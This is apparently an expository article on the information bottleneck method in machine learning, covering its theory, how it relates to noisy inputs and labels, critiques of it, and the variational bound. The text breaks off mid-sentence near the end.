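# The information bottleneck as a defence against noisy inputs and noisy labels in neural networks

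## The objective and the kinds of noise it faces

The information bottleneck (IB) is a method for compressing one variable while keeping the information it contains about another. In machine learning, the first variable is usually the input to a neural network, such as a photograph, and the second is the target the network learns to predict, such as the name of the animal in the picture. The compressed version is the network's representation, meaning the numbers its earlier layers compute from the input and its last layers turn into a prediction. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek introduced the idea in *The information bottleneck method* (1999) as a problem about signals in general. Deep-learning researchers adopted it as a training objective well over a decade later.

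The information bottleneck is an appealing defence against noisy inputs because it favours representations that discard information irrelevant to the target. A photograph of an animal contains grain, glare and background that have no bearing on the animal's name, and a representation that discards them cannot pass them on to the prediction. This argument does not extend to errors in the target, because the target defines which information is relevant.

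### Information in bits

The entropy of a variable, $H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$, measures how uncertain its value is. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy and a fair eight-sided die has 3.

Mutual information measures how much of that uncertainty another variable removes: $I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X|Y)$, where $H(X|Y)$ is the average entropy left in $X$ once $Y$ is known. Learning that the eight-sided die came up even cuts the possibilities from eight to four, so the roll and its parity share 1 bit. Mutual information is symmetric and never negative, and it equals zero exactly when the two variables are independent.

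Conditional mutual information, $I(X;Y|Z)$, is the information $X$ and $Y$ share once $Z$ is known. Two independent fair coin tosses share 0 bits, but they share 1 bit once you know whether they match, because you can then work out one from the other. Conditioning can therefore create a dependence as well as remove one.

Three variables form a Markov chain, $Y - X - Z$, when $Z$ depends on $Y$ only through $X$. Suppose $Y$ is a coin toss, $X$ is a messenger's report of it that is wrong 10% of the time, and $Z$ is a second messenger's account of the first report, also wrong 10% of the time. Someone who has the first report learns nothing more about the toss from the second. By the data-processing inequality, information cannot increase along such a chain, so $I(Z;Y) \le I(X;Y)$ and $I(Z;Y) \le I(Z;X)$. The first report carries 0.53 bits about the toss and the second carries 0.32, and no way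 of processing the first report could raise the second above 0.53.

### From distortion to relevance

The 1999 problem grew out of rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with lossy compression. An encoder $p(z|x)$ assigns each input $x$ to a codeword $z$, possibly at random, and a distortion function $d(x,z)$ scores how badly the codeword stands in for the input. The theory then asks for the fewest bits that keep the average distortion below a limit $D$:

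$$R(D) = \min_{p(z|x)\,:\;\mathbb{E}[d(x,z)] \le D} I(X;Z)$$

Tishby and colleagues set out to remove the need to supply the distortion function $d$. Choosing $d$ amounts to choosing which features matter, and usually nobody knows the right choice. Their main example is speech. A transcript has an entropy orders of magnitude below that of the sound wave, so the wave can be compressed enormously without losing a word. But it is very hard to write down a distortion function on sound waves that is small for a change of accent and large for a change of consonant.

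What people often do have is a second variable recorded alongside the first, and the 1999 paper lets that variable settle the question. If $Y$ is the transcript, the timbre of the voice is mostly disposable. If $Y$ is the speaker's identity, timbre becomes the thing to keep. The problem is then to spend as few bits as possible on $X$ while holding on to a required amount $\alpha$ of information about $Y$:

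$$\min_{p(z|x)} I(Z;X) \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(Z;Y) \ge \alpha$$

The encoder receives only $X$, so $Y - X - Z$ is a Markov chain, and the representation $Z$ cannot contain more information about the target $Y$ than $X$ does.

Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, trace a close variant of the information bottleneck to a 1975 paper by Witsenhausen and Wyner, who used it to simplify a proof about common information. They also connect it to the older idea of a minimal sufficient statistic. A statistic of $X$ is sufficient for $Y$ if it keeps all the information $X$ contains about $Y$, and it is minimal if it can be computed from any other sufficient statistic. Minimality matters because the whole input is trivially sufficient. The information bottleneck relaxes this idea by allowing the encoder to be random and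 to lose some information about the target in exchange for a shorter code.

### What β controls

Attaching a multiplier to the constraint turns the problem into a single objective:

$$\min_{p(z|x)} \; -I(Z;Y) + \beta\, I(Z;X)$$

Training increases the first part, the prediction term, and decreases the second, the compression term. Tishby and colleagues put the multiplier on the prediction term instead and minimised $I(Z;X) - \beta' I(Z;Y)$. The two versions have the same solutions when $\beta = 1/\beta'$, so a large multiplier in their paper corresponds to a small one here, where β always multiplies the compression term.

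At $\beta = 0$ compression has no weight in the objective, so any representation that keeps all the information about the target is optimal, including a copy of the whole input. For positive $\beta$, an extra bit about the input is worth keeping only if it adds at least $\beta$ bits about the target.

At the other extreme, once β reaches 1, a constant representation, which ignores the input, minimises the objective. The data-processing inequality gives $I(Z;Y) \le I(Z;X)$, so the objective is at least $(\beta - 1)\,I(Z;X)$. This bound cannot be negative when β is at least 1, and a constant representation achieves zero. *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck* (Wu, Fischer and colleagues, 2019) gives this argument and then shows that learning can fail at much smaller values of β.

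Label noise narrows the range of β in which the method learns anything. In their opening experiment, Wu and colleagues used handwritten 0s and 1s from MNIST, a standard set of digit images, and flipped each training label with probability 0.2. They trained networks on an approximate version of the objective at many values of β. Accuracy on the true labels was no better than guessing when β was above roughly 0.31, and rose sharply below that. For exact information quantities, the paper's sufficient condition guarantees a non-trivial solution for any β below $(1 - 2 \times 0.2)^2 = 0.36$ if the two classes are equally common and the images identify them perfectly. Wu and colleagues note that limited model capacity acts like extra uncertainty about the target, which would help explain the lower threshold in the experiment. With heavier noise, they saw thresholds near 0.002.

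### The exact solution for small problems

When $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ each take finitely many values and the joint distribution $p(x,y)$ is known, the optimal encoder has to satisfy three equations:

$$p(z|x) = \frac{p(z)}{W(x)} \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{\beta}\, D_{KL}\big[p(y|x)\,\|\,p(y|z)\big]\right)$$

$$p(z) = \sum_x p(z|x)\,p(x), \qquad p(y|z) = \frac{1}{p(z)}\sum_x p(y|x)\,p(z|x)\,p(x)$$

$W(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. $D_{KL}[p\|q] = \sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It replaces the earlier distortion function, but it follows from the derivation rather than being chosen. An input tends to go to codewords that imply similar predictions to its own. A small β makes the assignment nearly deterministic, while a large β makes it more random. Two inputs with the same $p(y|x)$ receive the same encoding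 however else they differ, which is the basis of the argument that compression discards nuisances.

The equations are circular, since each distribution depends on the others. Tishby and colleagues solve them by alternation, extending the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm from rate-distortion theory:

1. Start from some encoder $p(z|x)$.
2. Compute how often each codeword occurs, $p(z)$, and what it implies about the target, $p(y|z)$.
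3. Recompute the encoder from the first equation, and return to step 2 until nothing changes.

In a toy example of the procedure, $X$ is one of four equally likely photographs: a dog on grass, a dog on a sofa, a cat on grass, or a cat on a sofa. $Y$ is whether the animal will fetch a ball, which has probability 0.9 for either dog and 0.1 for either cat. The photograph has 2 bits of entropy and carries 0.53 bits of information about $Y$. The encoder has two codewords, and it initially assigns each dog photograph to the first codeword with probability 0.6 and each cat photograph to the first codeword with probability 0.4.

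At $\beta = 0.3$, the figure for dogs rises to 0.70, 0.86 and 0.97 in three rounds and settles near 0.997, while the figure for cats falls by the same amounts. The final code retains 0.52 of the 0.53 bits about fetching, but only 0.97 of the 2 bits about the photograph, and nothing about grass or sofa. At $\beta = 0.8$, the same start gives 0.58, 0.56 and 0.55, and the figure then falls towards 0.5, where the code no longer depends on the photograph.

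The alternation always converges, because every step lowers the same quantity and that quantity has a floor, but it doesn't always reach the best encoder. The quantity is convex in each distribution separately but not in all of them together, so different starting points can lead to different answers. Agmon (2023), in *The Information Bottleneck's Ordinary Differential Equation*, stresses that the three equations are necessary for an optimum but not sufficient. Suboptimal solutions also satisfy them, and these collide with the optimal solution or replace it as the optimum at particular values of β, where the optimal code changes its structure. In the toy case one such value is 0.64, above which the two codewords become indistinguishable. Near these critical values, the alternation can need far more rounds to converge.

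A more basic limit is that the algorithm requires the full table $p(x,y)$. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy know of only one adaptation to continuous variables, for jointly Gaussian $X$ and $Y$. They consider more complicated distributions infeasible even numerically, especially when only samples are available. Photographs have such distributions and are available only as samples, so training neural networks on them requires computable bounds on the two information terms.

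### Noise in the input

If the task is now to name the animal in one of the dog photographs, anything that affects the picture but is irrelevant to the correct label is a nuisance, written $N$. The sofa, fog, motion blur and sensor grain are all nuisances.

Random input corruption is the case where such disturbances occur without regard to the classifier. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built the standard test of it by applying 15 kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to the validation images of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. They score a classifier $f$ by its average accuracy over corruptions $c$:

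$$\mathbb{E}_{c}\big[P(f(c(x)) = y)\big]$$

An adversarial perturbation is a small change $\delta$ that somebody has computed in order to make this particular classifier fail. The usual score is the worst case within a size limit $b$:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p < b} P(f(x+\delta) = y)$$

The difference matters for the information bottleneck because both of its terms are averages over a fixed distribution of inputs. That distribution includes any fog in the training photographs, but not attacks, which depend on the finished classifier and may use inputs that have almost no probability under $p(x)$. Random corruption can fall outside the distribution too. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on their corruptions, so that the test measures how well a network handles corruptions it has not seen. Corruption can also destroy the information about the label, as when fog hides the dog completely,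 and by the data-processing inequality no representation can then restore it.

### Noise in the labels

With label noise, the photograph is unchanged but the annotator makes mistakes. Here $Y$ is the clean label and $\tilde{Y}$ is the observed label used in training. The definitions below follow *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026).

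Under class-conditional label noise, the chance of an error depends only on the correct class, $P(\tilde{y}\,|\,x,y) = P(\tilde{y}\,|\,y)$, so a table $T_{ij}$ of the probabilities that class $i$ receives label $j$ fully describes the noise. Symmetric noise spreads the errors evenly across the other classes. With ten classes and a 20% error rate, a dog is labelled "cat" about 2.2% of the time, and "truck" just as often. Asymmetric noise sends most of the errors to one related class, such as dogs labelled "cat". *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026) describes asymmetric noise as harder for learning methods because the wrong labels look plausible.

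With instance-dependent label noise, the probability of an error depends on the input as well as the true class, and is written $P(\tilde{y}\,|\,x,y)$. A dark, blurry photograph of a dog, for example, is more likely to be labelled a cat than a sharp one. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) describes this as the better model of real annotation errors. Class-conditional noise depends only on the true class, so $I(X;\tilde{Y}|Y) = 0$. Under instance-dependent noise $I(X;\tilde{Y}|Y) > 0$, which means the photograph contains information about the mistake beyond what it reveals about the animal.

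Islam and colleagues produce such noise deliberately by degrading an image, having a pool of classifiers vote on the degraded version, and using the votes as a noisy label. In one example, they lower the contrast of a dog picture until the fur and snout vanish and only a silhouette is left, which looks like a black cat. They built 90 benchmark settings this way from two image collections and one table of personal records. On some of these settings, two popular methods for learning from noisy labels failed in ways that did not appear at comparable noise levels when the errors came from unreliable annotators. The error rate alone is therefore a poor predictor of how much damage label noise will do.

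### Noise on both sides, and graphs

Two-sided noise is noise in both inputs and targets. *Robust Learning under Hybrid Noise* (2024) calls it hybrid noise and describes it as very common in practice. The input and label errors may be independent, as when a faulty sensor speckles the photographs and a clerk separately mistypes some labels. They may also have a common cause, in which case the noise is shared. For example, if the training set contains the low-contrast photograph together with the label "cat" that the low contrast produced, the defect in the input gives information about the error in the label. Shared noise satisfies the same inequality as instance-dependent label noise, $I(X;\tilde{Y}|Y) > 0$, but $X$ is itself corrupted.

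In graph learning, an ordinary way of preparing the data can put errors in both the inputs and the labels, whereas with photographs this would usually be a coincidence. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as scientific papers joined by citations. A graph neural network computes a representation for each node by repeatedly combining it with those of its neighbours, so after three layers a paper's representation draws on papers up to three citations away. In node classification, the network predicts a label for each node, such as the paper's field. In link prediction, it predicts whether an edge exists between two nodes, typically by combining their representations into one and converting that into a probability.

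In node classification, the edges are inputs and the field labels are targets, so a false citation and a wrong field are separate errors. In link prediction, edges are both inputs and targets. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Combating Bilateral Edge Noise for Robust Link Prediction*, point out that the usual procedure randomly splits the edges of one observed graph into inputs and targets. If the citation database contains false edges, they end up in both groups. Zhou and colleagues call this bilateral edge noise, which they formally define as false edges added at random to the input graph and to the targets, each with its own noise ratio, while the node features stay clean. A ratio of 40% means 40 false edges for every 100 true ones.

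Random additions like these put noise in both the input and the targets, but the noise in one is not necessarily related to the noise in the other. In real databases, the two can be related. For example, indexing software might confuse two authors with the same surname and repeatedly credit one with the other's citations. The false edges then cluster around the same few papers in both the input and the targets, so a network can learn to predict the false targets from the false inputs.

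## Why compression discards irrelevant input information

Much input noise is independent of the target, unlike the clustered false citations in the last example. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (Achille and Soatto, 2017) proved a limit on how much information a representation can contain about such noise. Compressing the representation lowers that limit.

### The nuisance bound

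The proof makes two assumptions. The nuisance $N$ is independent of the target $Y$, so $I(Y;N) = 0$. And $(Y,N) \to X \to Z$ is a Markov chain, which means that the label and the nuisance affect the representation only through the input. It follows that

$$I(Z;N) \le I(Z;X) - I(Z;Y)$$

The right-hand side is the representation's information about the input minus its information about the target. The proof takes four steps:

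1. By the data-processing inequality, the representation has no more information about the label and nuisance together than about the input: $I(Z;Y,N) \le I(Z;X)$.
2. The chain rule for mutual information splits the left-hand side into $I(Z;N) + I(Z;Y|N)$. Rearranging gives $I(Z;N) \le I(Z;X) - I(Z;Y|N)$.
3. *This step uses independence.* Because $N$ is independent of $Y$, $H(Y|N) = H(Y)$. Extra knowledge never raises entropy on average, so $H(Y|Z,N) \le H(Y|Z)$. Therefore $I(Z;Y|N) = H(Y) - H(Y|Z,N) \ge H(Y) - H(Y|Z) = I(Z;Y)$.
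4. Replacing $I(Z;Y|N)$ in step 2 with the smaller quantity $I(Z;Y)$ gives the bound.

If the nuisance is related to the target, $H(Y|N)$ is below $H(Y)$ and step 3 can fail, so shared noise needs separate treatment.

Achille and Soatto rejected the perhaps more natural definition of a nuisance as a variable that adds no information about the label once the input is known, $I(Y;N|X) = 0$. They considered it too weak because, when the input determines the label, every variable satisfies it, including the label itself.

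### An example with four bits

Suppose the input $X$ consists of four independent fair coin tosses, so it has 4 bits of entropy. The first toss is the label $Y$ and the other three are the nuisance $N$. The table compares three encoders, with information in bits.

| Encoder | $I(Z;X)$ | $I(Z;Y)$ | Bound on $I(Z;N)$ | Actual $I(Z;N)$ | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies $X$ | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | $4\beta - 1$ |
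| Keeps the label bit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | $\beta - 1$ |
| Keeps nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The encoder that keeps only the label bit has the lowest objective for every β between 0 and 1, although at β = 0 the encoder that copies the input does equally well. The encoder that keeps nothing also discards all nuisance information, and only the prediction term rules it out. The prediction term also determines which bit is kept. An encoder that kept one nuisance bit and dropped the label bit would be just as compressed, but its objective would be β instead of β − 1.

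The bound covers all the nuisances jointly, which matters when testing a network for invariance. Consider an encoder that outputs the label together with a bit for whether the first two nuisance bits match. It has no information about either nuisance bit alone, so testing each one separately would find nothing wrong. But it has 1 bit of information about the pair, which appears as the excess of $I(Z;X) = 2$ over $I(Z;Y) = 1$. *When sufficiency is insufficient* (2025), a study of how neural activity might represent probabilities, recommends minimality as a test for a similar reason. The usual tests isolate nuisances that the experimenter already knows about, and a network that merely passes its input along can perform as well as one that has extracted the relevant part.

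### When minimal means invariant

For a sufficient representation, $I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y)$, so the bound becomes $I(Z;X) - I(X;Y)$. The data fix the second term, so only reducing $I(Z;X)$ lowers the bound. A minimal sufficient representation therefore has the lowest bound of any sufficient representation.

Achille and Soatto also needed the converse, that a representation with excess information about the input must contain information about some nuisance. For any data with discrete labels, they construct a nuisance that is independent of the label and that, together with the label, determines the input exactly. The construction arranges the possible inputs in some order and draws $N$ as a random number between 0 and 1. Given the label, the input is the one that lies a fraction $N$ of the way through the distribution $p(x|y)$. For this nuisance,

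$$I(Z;N) = I(Z;X) - I(X;Y) - \epsilon, \qquad 0 \le \epsilon \le H(Y|X)$$

If the input determines the label, then $H(Y|X) = 0$ and the residual $\epsilon$ is zero. A sufficient representation is then invariant to every nuisance if and only if it is minimal.

If the input leaves some doubt about the label, the result is weaker, and Achille and Soatto call the representation "maximally insensitive" to nuisances. In the earlier toy example of four photographs, suppose dogs usually fetch and cats usually do not. The minimal sufficient representation is then the species. It carries 1 bit of information about the photograph and 0.53 bits about fetching, so the bound allows up to 0.47 bits about a nuisance. If dogs come before cats in the ordering, the constructed nuisance shares 0.2 bits with the species and $\epsilon$ is 0.27. Every sufficient representation must reveal the species, so none can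 contain less than those 0.2 bits. Achille and Soatto expect the residual to be negligible in practice, because an input usually determines its label almost completely.

*A Separation Principle for Control in the Age of Deep Learning* (Achille and Soatto, 2017) defines invariance statistically. Invariants must be uninformative about the nuisance, but they need not be constant. A random encoder may give different outputs for the same dog on grass and on a sofa, provided nobody could infer the background from the output.

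The same argument applies between the layers of a network. If layer $Z_2$ receives its information from layer $Z_1$ and is still sufficient, then $I(Z_2;N) \le I(Z_1;Z_2) - I(X;Y)$. Restricting the flow between the layers, for example with a smaller layer or random noise, therefore tightens the limit on how much information $Z_2$ can hold about the nuisance $N$. Adding layers can tighten this limit but not loosen it, though each added layer makes it harder to train the network to keep the last layer sufficient.

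Achille and Soatto trained a classifier to recognise 40 attributes in face photographs and used a second network to reconstruct the faces from the classifier's representation. When they increased a related penalty, on the information in the classifier's weights, the reconstructed backgrounds and hairstyles became more random but the facial features remained. This agrees with the theory, although reconstructed pictures are only indirect evidence about mutual information.

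A trained network may also fail to find the representation that the theory describes. *Discovery and Separation of Features for Invariant Representation Learning* (2019) accepts that the objective is enough in theory to remove nuisances, but describes it as difficult to optimise. The encoder must be powerful enough to separate the predictive factors from the nuisances, so that compression removes only the nuisances. The paper's alternative is to learn two independent representations, one for the predictive factors and one for the nuisances.

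### Lost information and worst cases

A representation can be invariant to noise without correcting the errors that the noise causes. Suppose a label is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the input is a copy of it that noise flips 10% of the time. The flip is independent of the label, so it counts as a nuisance. If an encoder outputs the input unchanged, its output contains no information about whether a flip occurred, because 0 and 1 are equally likely either way. The output is therefore perfectly invariant to the noise, but using it to predict the label still gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, because no encoder can restore information that the input has lost.

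Because the information terms are averages, rare failures barely affect them. Suppose the label is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and an encoder outputs the correct label unless a particular pattern of pixels appears, when it outputs the opposite. If the pattern occurs in one photograph in a thousand, independently of the label, the prediction term falls by only 0.011 bits, and the output still has no information about whether the pattern was present. But an attacker who can add the pattern can make the classifier wrong every time. *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (Korshunova and Stutz, 2021) reports tests on trained networks that also found the method is not a strong defence by itself.

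Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020), in *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*, replace the average with a worst case. They consider every input distribution that an attacker could produce by moving each input at most a set distance, and take the smallest mutual information between input and representation, $I_{\text{worst}}$. With $K$ equally common classes, any classifier that uses the representation has an error rate under attack of at least

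$$1 - \frac{I_{\text{worst}} + 1}{\log_2 K}$$

With ten classes, if only 1 bit of information survives the worst-case attack, at least 40% of inputs can be attacked successfully. Robustness therefore requires a minimum amount of information to survive the attack, while the compression term only acts to reduce information. Reaching that minimum does not guarantee robustness, because the surviving information might concern the background instead of the animal.

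### Distances and decision margins

Mutual information does not change under invertible maps. Suppose an encoder assigns dog photographs to the whole numbers from 1 to 500 and cat photographs to those from 501 to 1,000. A second encoder relabels the same codes so that dogs get the even numbers and cats the odd ones. Both terms of the objective are identical for the two encoders. But a classifier can separate dogs from cats with a single threshold on the first encoder's codes, while on the second encoder's codes its output has to switch between dog and cat at every consecutive number.

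Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, use this property to argue that the objective leaves out two things a classifier needs, simple decisions and robustness to small distortions. In one of their examples, each input has two coordinates. In the first class, the first coordinate runs from 0 to 0.5 and the second stays close to 0. In the second class, the first coordinate stays close to 0 and the second runs from 0.5 to 1. One network outputs the sum of the coordinates and another outputs only the second coordinate. Amjad and Geiger treat the two networks as equal under the objective. However, the summing network's outputs for the two classes meet at about 0.5, leaving no margin, while the other network's outputs leave a gap from about 0 to 0.5. If noise moves a point of the second class from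 (0, 0.5) to (0, 0.4), the summing network, with its threshold at 0.5, misclassifies it, but the other network, with a threshold at 0.25, still classifies it correctly.

They also compare two networks that agree on every input that can occur in the data but differ on the inputs in between. The first network's output changes gradually there, while the second's jumps sharply just outside the data. The objective has the same value for both, although a slightly distorted input can cross one of the second network's jumps.

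The first complaint, about simple decisions, has a reply in Dubois, Kiela and colleagues (2020), *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck*. They count only the information that a chosen family of classifiers can use, such as all classifiers with a straight decision boundary. For a family $\mathcal{V}$, the usable information about the target is

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \to Y) = H(Y) - \min_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f(Y|Z)\big]$$

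where $f(Y|Z)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. With straight boundaries, the representation with dogs on even numbers now scores far worse than the one with a single threshold.

Dubois and colleagues change the compression term in the same way. They give arbitrary labels to examples within a class, for instance by marking random dog photographs as heads or tails, and train the encoder so that no classifier in the family can predict these labels. They prove that if the encoder fully achieves this and keeps all the usable information about the target, every classifier in the family that fits the training data best also achieves the best possible test loss, assuming that the input determines the target label. In experiments on 562 trained networks, they found that this version of minimality correlated strongly with performance on new data. They also cite the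 success of invertible networks, which discard no information about the input, as evidence that generalisation does not require a small $I(Z;X)$.

The complaint about small distortions calls for a penalty that depends on distances between inputs. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2019), in *Extracting robust and accurate features via a robust information bottleneck*, add the Fisher information of the representation, which measures how quickly its distribution changes as the input moves:

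$$\Phi(Z|X) = \mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla_x \log p(Z|X)\|^2\big]$$

For an output that is a weighted sum of the input coordinates plus standard Gaussian noise, this penalty equals the sum of the squared weights. If such noise is added to the outputs of the two networks in Amjad and Geiger's example, the penalty is 2 for the network that sums both coordinates and 1 for the more robust network, which uses only the second.

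Pensia and colleagues defend part of what Amjad and Geiger criticise. They argue that relabelling a representation's values should not change its robustness, and smooth invertible changes to $Z$ do not affect their own penalty. They object that the ordinary objective is also unaffected by invertible changes to $X$. Stretching the input in one direction changes how far an attacker can move it relative to the data, and the objective should reflect that. The two positions are compatible because Amjad and Geiger are concerned with the layout of $Z$, which determines how simple the final decision can be, while Pensia and colleagues are concerned with the layout of $X$, which determines which distortions are small.

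The Fisher penalty also limits $I(Z;X)$, so a representation with low sensitivity is necessarily somewhat compressed. *ITSA* (2022) reports that in stereo matching, the task of estimating depth from a pair of images, networks with a Fisher penalty did better in a new domain than networks with the ordinary information bottleneck. But Zhu and colleagues criticise the penalty because it is an average and because it measures the response to infinitesimally small changes.

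### Labels that the input determines

Achille and Soatto's result is simplest when the input determines the label, but the information bottleneck objective has unusual properties in that case. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios*, argue that this case includes most real classification problems. In most training sets each image appears only once, so the image determines the label within the training set even if annotators would disagree about it.

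*Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios* starts from the largest $I(Z;Y)$ that an encoder can achieve for each value of $I(Z;X)$. When the input determines the label, this maximum rises by one bit for each additional bit of $I(Z;X)$ until it reaches $H(Y)$, and then stays flat. The paper draws three caveats from this shape.

First, β no longer controls the amount of compression. Every β strictly between 0 and 1 gives the same optimum, the corner where $I(Z;X) = I(Z;Y) = H(Y)$. At β = 1, every point on the slope is optimal, and at β = 0, every point on the flat part is optimal. In the four-bit example, the encoder that keeps the label is optimal at both β = 0.01 and β = 0.99.

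The second caveat is that an optimal representation can be trivial. Suppose an encoder outputs the correct label with probability $\alpha$ and 0 otherwise. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, this encoder reaches every point on the slope. It compresses by randomly discarding the label, and does not learn, for example, that a border collie is more like a golden retriever than a teapot.

The third caveat is that when a network with several layers makes no errors, its layers can differ in how much they compress the input but not in how much information they contain about the label. The last layer must contain all $H(Y)$ bits about the label, and by the data-processing inequality every earlier layer must too. Earlier work had suggested that later layers trade some of this information for more compression.

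All three caveats hold approximately when the labels are nearly a function of the input. The discrepancies are of order $-\delta \log \delta$, where $\delta$ measures how far the labels are from being such a function.

Compression still removes nuisances despite these caveats. At the corner, $I(Z;X) - I(Z;Y) = 0$, so the nuisance bound is zero, and Kolchinsky and colleagues note that the ordinary objective is a robust way to find the corner because the exact value of β does not matter. Even the encoder that randomly forgets the label keeps no nuisance information. The caveats matter more for someone who wants to compress further and give up some prediction in a controlled way.

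Kolchinsky and colleagues square the compression term and minimise $-I(Z;Y) + \beta\, I(Z;X)^2$. On the sloped part of the information curve, both information terms equal the same value $r$, so the objective becomes $-r + \beta r^2$, which is lowest at $r = 1/(2\beta)$. For ten equally common digits, which have 3.32 bits of entropy, setting β to 0.5 puts the minimum at 1 bit. Rodríguez Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2019), in *The Convex Information Bottleneck Lagrangian*, extend the idea from squares to a family of convex functions. When the shape of the curve is known, they can calculate the multiplier for a desired amount of compression in advance, instead of training at many values and picking one.

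Kolchinsky and colleagues tested both objectives on MNIST digits, using a network with a noisy two-number representation. The ordinary objective produced only three kinds of solution: no compression, the corner with one tight cluster per digit, and a single cluster with no information. The collapse to a single cluster came at β of about 0.45 instead of the theoretical 1, which they attributed to practical details of the optimisation. The squared objective produced 10, 6, 3 and 1 clusters as β increased, but the clusters had little meaning. One three-cluster solution put the digit 1 in one cluster, 7 in another and the other eight digits in the third, and repeated runs grouped the digits differently. The squared term restores control over the amount of compression but does not make the result more useful.

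### Networks without randomness

Ordinary neural networks are deterministic, so the same photograph always produces the same representation. Therefore $H(Z|X) = 0$, and the compression term equals the entropy of $Z$. Amjad and Geiger show that determinism makes the objective either infinite or useless for gradient-based training.

When the inputs vary continuously, $I(Z;X)$ is infinite for almost every choice of weights, because a continuous value can store unlimited information in its decimal places and the network almost never erases all of them. A theorem proves this for common activation functions (the functions that a network applies to each neuron's output), including tanh, the sigmoid and the leaky ReLU. Estimating $I(Z;X)$ from samples therefore makes no sense, since any finite estimate reflects the estimator and the dataset instead of the true value.

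When the inputs take finitely many values, as in any training set, the compression term is finite but piecewise constant in the weights. With 60,000 distinct, equally weighted images, it is $\log_2 60{,}000$, or about 15.9 bits, as long as no two images receive exactly the same representation. A small change to the weights normally doesn't change this value. The term's gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so standard gradient-based training can't use it to learn how to compress.

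Random encoders solve this problem by adding continuous noise to the representation, which makes $I(Z;X)$ finite and lets it change smoothly with the weights. The noise also makes distances within the representation matter. Suppose an encoder places dogs at 0 and cats at 1, then adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The representation contains almost exactly 1 bit of information about the label. If the encoder places cats at 0.01 instead, the representation contains only about 0.002 bits, although the two arrangements would be equivalent without noise. The prediction term therefore rewards keeping the classes apart in the representation, but a small change to the photograph may still move its representation from one class to the other.

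Amjad and Geiger also consider applying the objective to the network's final decision, which can contain at most $\log_2 K$ bits for $K$ classes. This favours simple decisions but does not make the network more robust, since both networks in their two-coordinate example make the same decisions on clean data. Treating the outputs as class probabilities gives usable gradients, but the compression term then adds little because a choice among a few classes is already heavily compressed.

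In *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) redefine compression using an objective based on synergy, the information that features provide only in combination. For example, you need the results of both coin tosses to know whether they match. The researchers measured compression during training on a small classification problem with five activation functions. The standard compression term fell only for tanh, while theirs fell for all five. They attribute earlier reports of compression in tanh networks to injected randomness rather than a real loss of information. They sorted neuron outputs into bins to take their own measurements, which therefore show relative trends rather than exact amounts of information.

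Several groups had reported strong results from training networks with versions of the information bottleneck before Amjad and Geiger published their critique. Amjad and Geiger credit those results to the changes that made training possible (added noise, a built-in decision rule and computable substitutes for the information terms) rather than to the principle itself. They think it may be better to design penalties that directly enforce the properties a classifier needs.

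## Making the objective trainable with variational bounds

The variational information bottleneck (VIB) combines the added noise and computable substitutes that Amjad and Geiger credited for the bottleneck method's success. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues introduced it in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (2016) so that ordinary neural networks could train on the objective with standard gradient methods. "Variational" here means replacing a distribution that nobody can compute with a simpler one, which turns an exact quantity into a bound.

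### Why the exact terms are out of reach

An encoder network gives $p(z|x)$ directly for any photograph. But the compression term also depends on $p(z)$, the distribution of representations across all photographs, and the prediction term depends on $p(y|z)$, the distribution of labels for each representation. The alternating algorithm computes both as sums over the full table $p(x,y)$. For real photographs, those sums become integrals over every image that could occur, and a training set provides only samples from $p(x,y)$.

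### The two bounds

Both bounds follow from the fact that a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is never negative.

For the prediction term, Alemi and colleagues add a decoder $q(y|z)$, a second network that predicts the label from the representation. Because $D_{KL}[p(y|z)\,\|\,q(y|z)] \ge 0$, the decoder's average log-probability for the labels cannot exceed that of the true distribution $p(y|z)$. Therefore

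$$I(Z;Y) = H(Y) + \mathbb{E}[\log p(y|z)] \ge H(Y) + \mathbb{E}[\log q(y|z)]$$

The data fix $H(Y)$, so raising this lower bound means reducing $\mathbb{E}[-\log q(y|z)]$. This is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers.

For the compression term, they choose a prior $r(z)$ to stand in for $p(z)$. It is normally a standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension. Because $D_{KL}[p(z)\,\|\,r(z)] \ge 0$,

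$$I(Z;X) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(z|x)}{p(z)}\right] \le \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(z|x)}{r(z)}\right] = \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{KL}[p(z|x)\,\|\,r(z)]$$

The VIB loss is the sum of the two computable parts:

$$L_{VIB} = \mathbb{E}[-\log q(y|z)] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\, D_{KL}[p(z|x)\,\|\,r(z)]$$

After subtracting the constant $H(Y)$, this is never below the exact objective. Tavakoli and Bose (2026), in *What Should an Information Bottleneck Encoder Learn?*, give the size of the gap:

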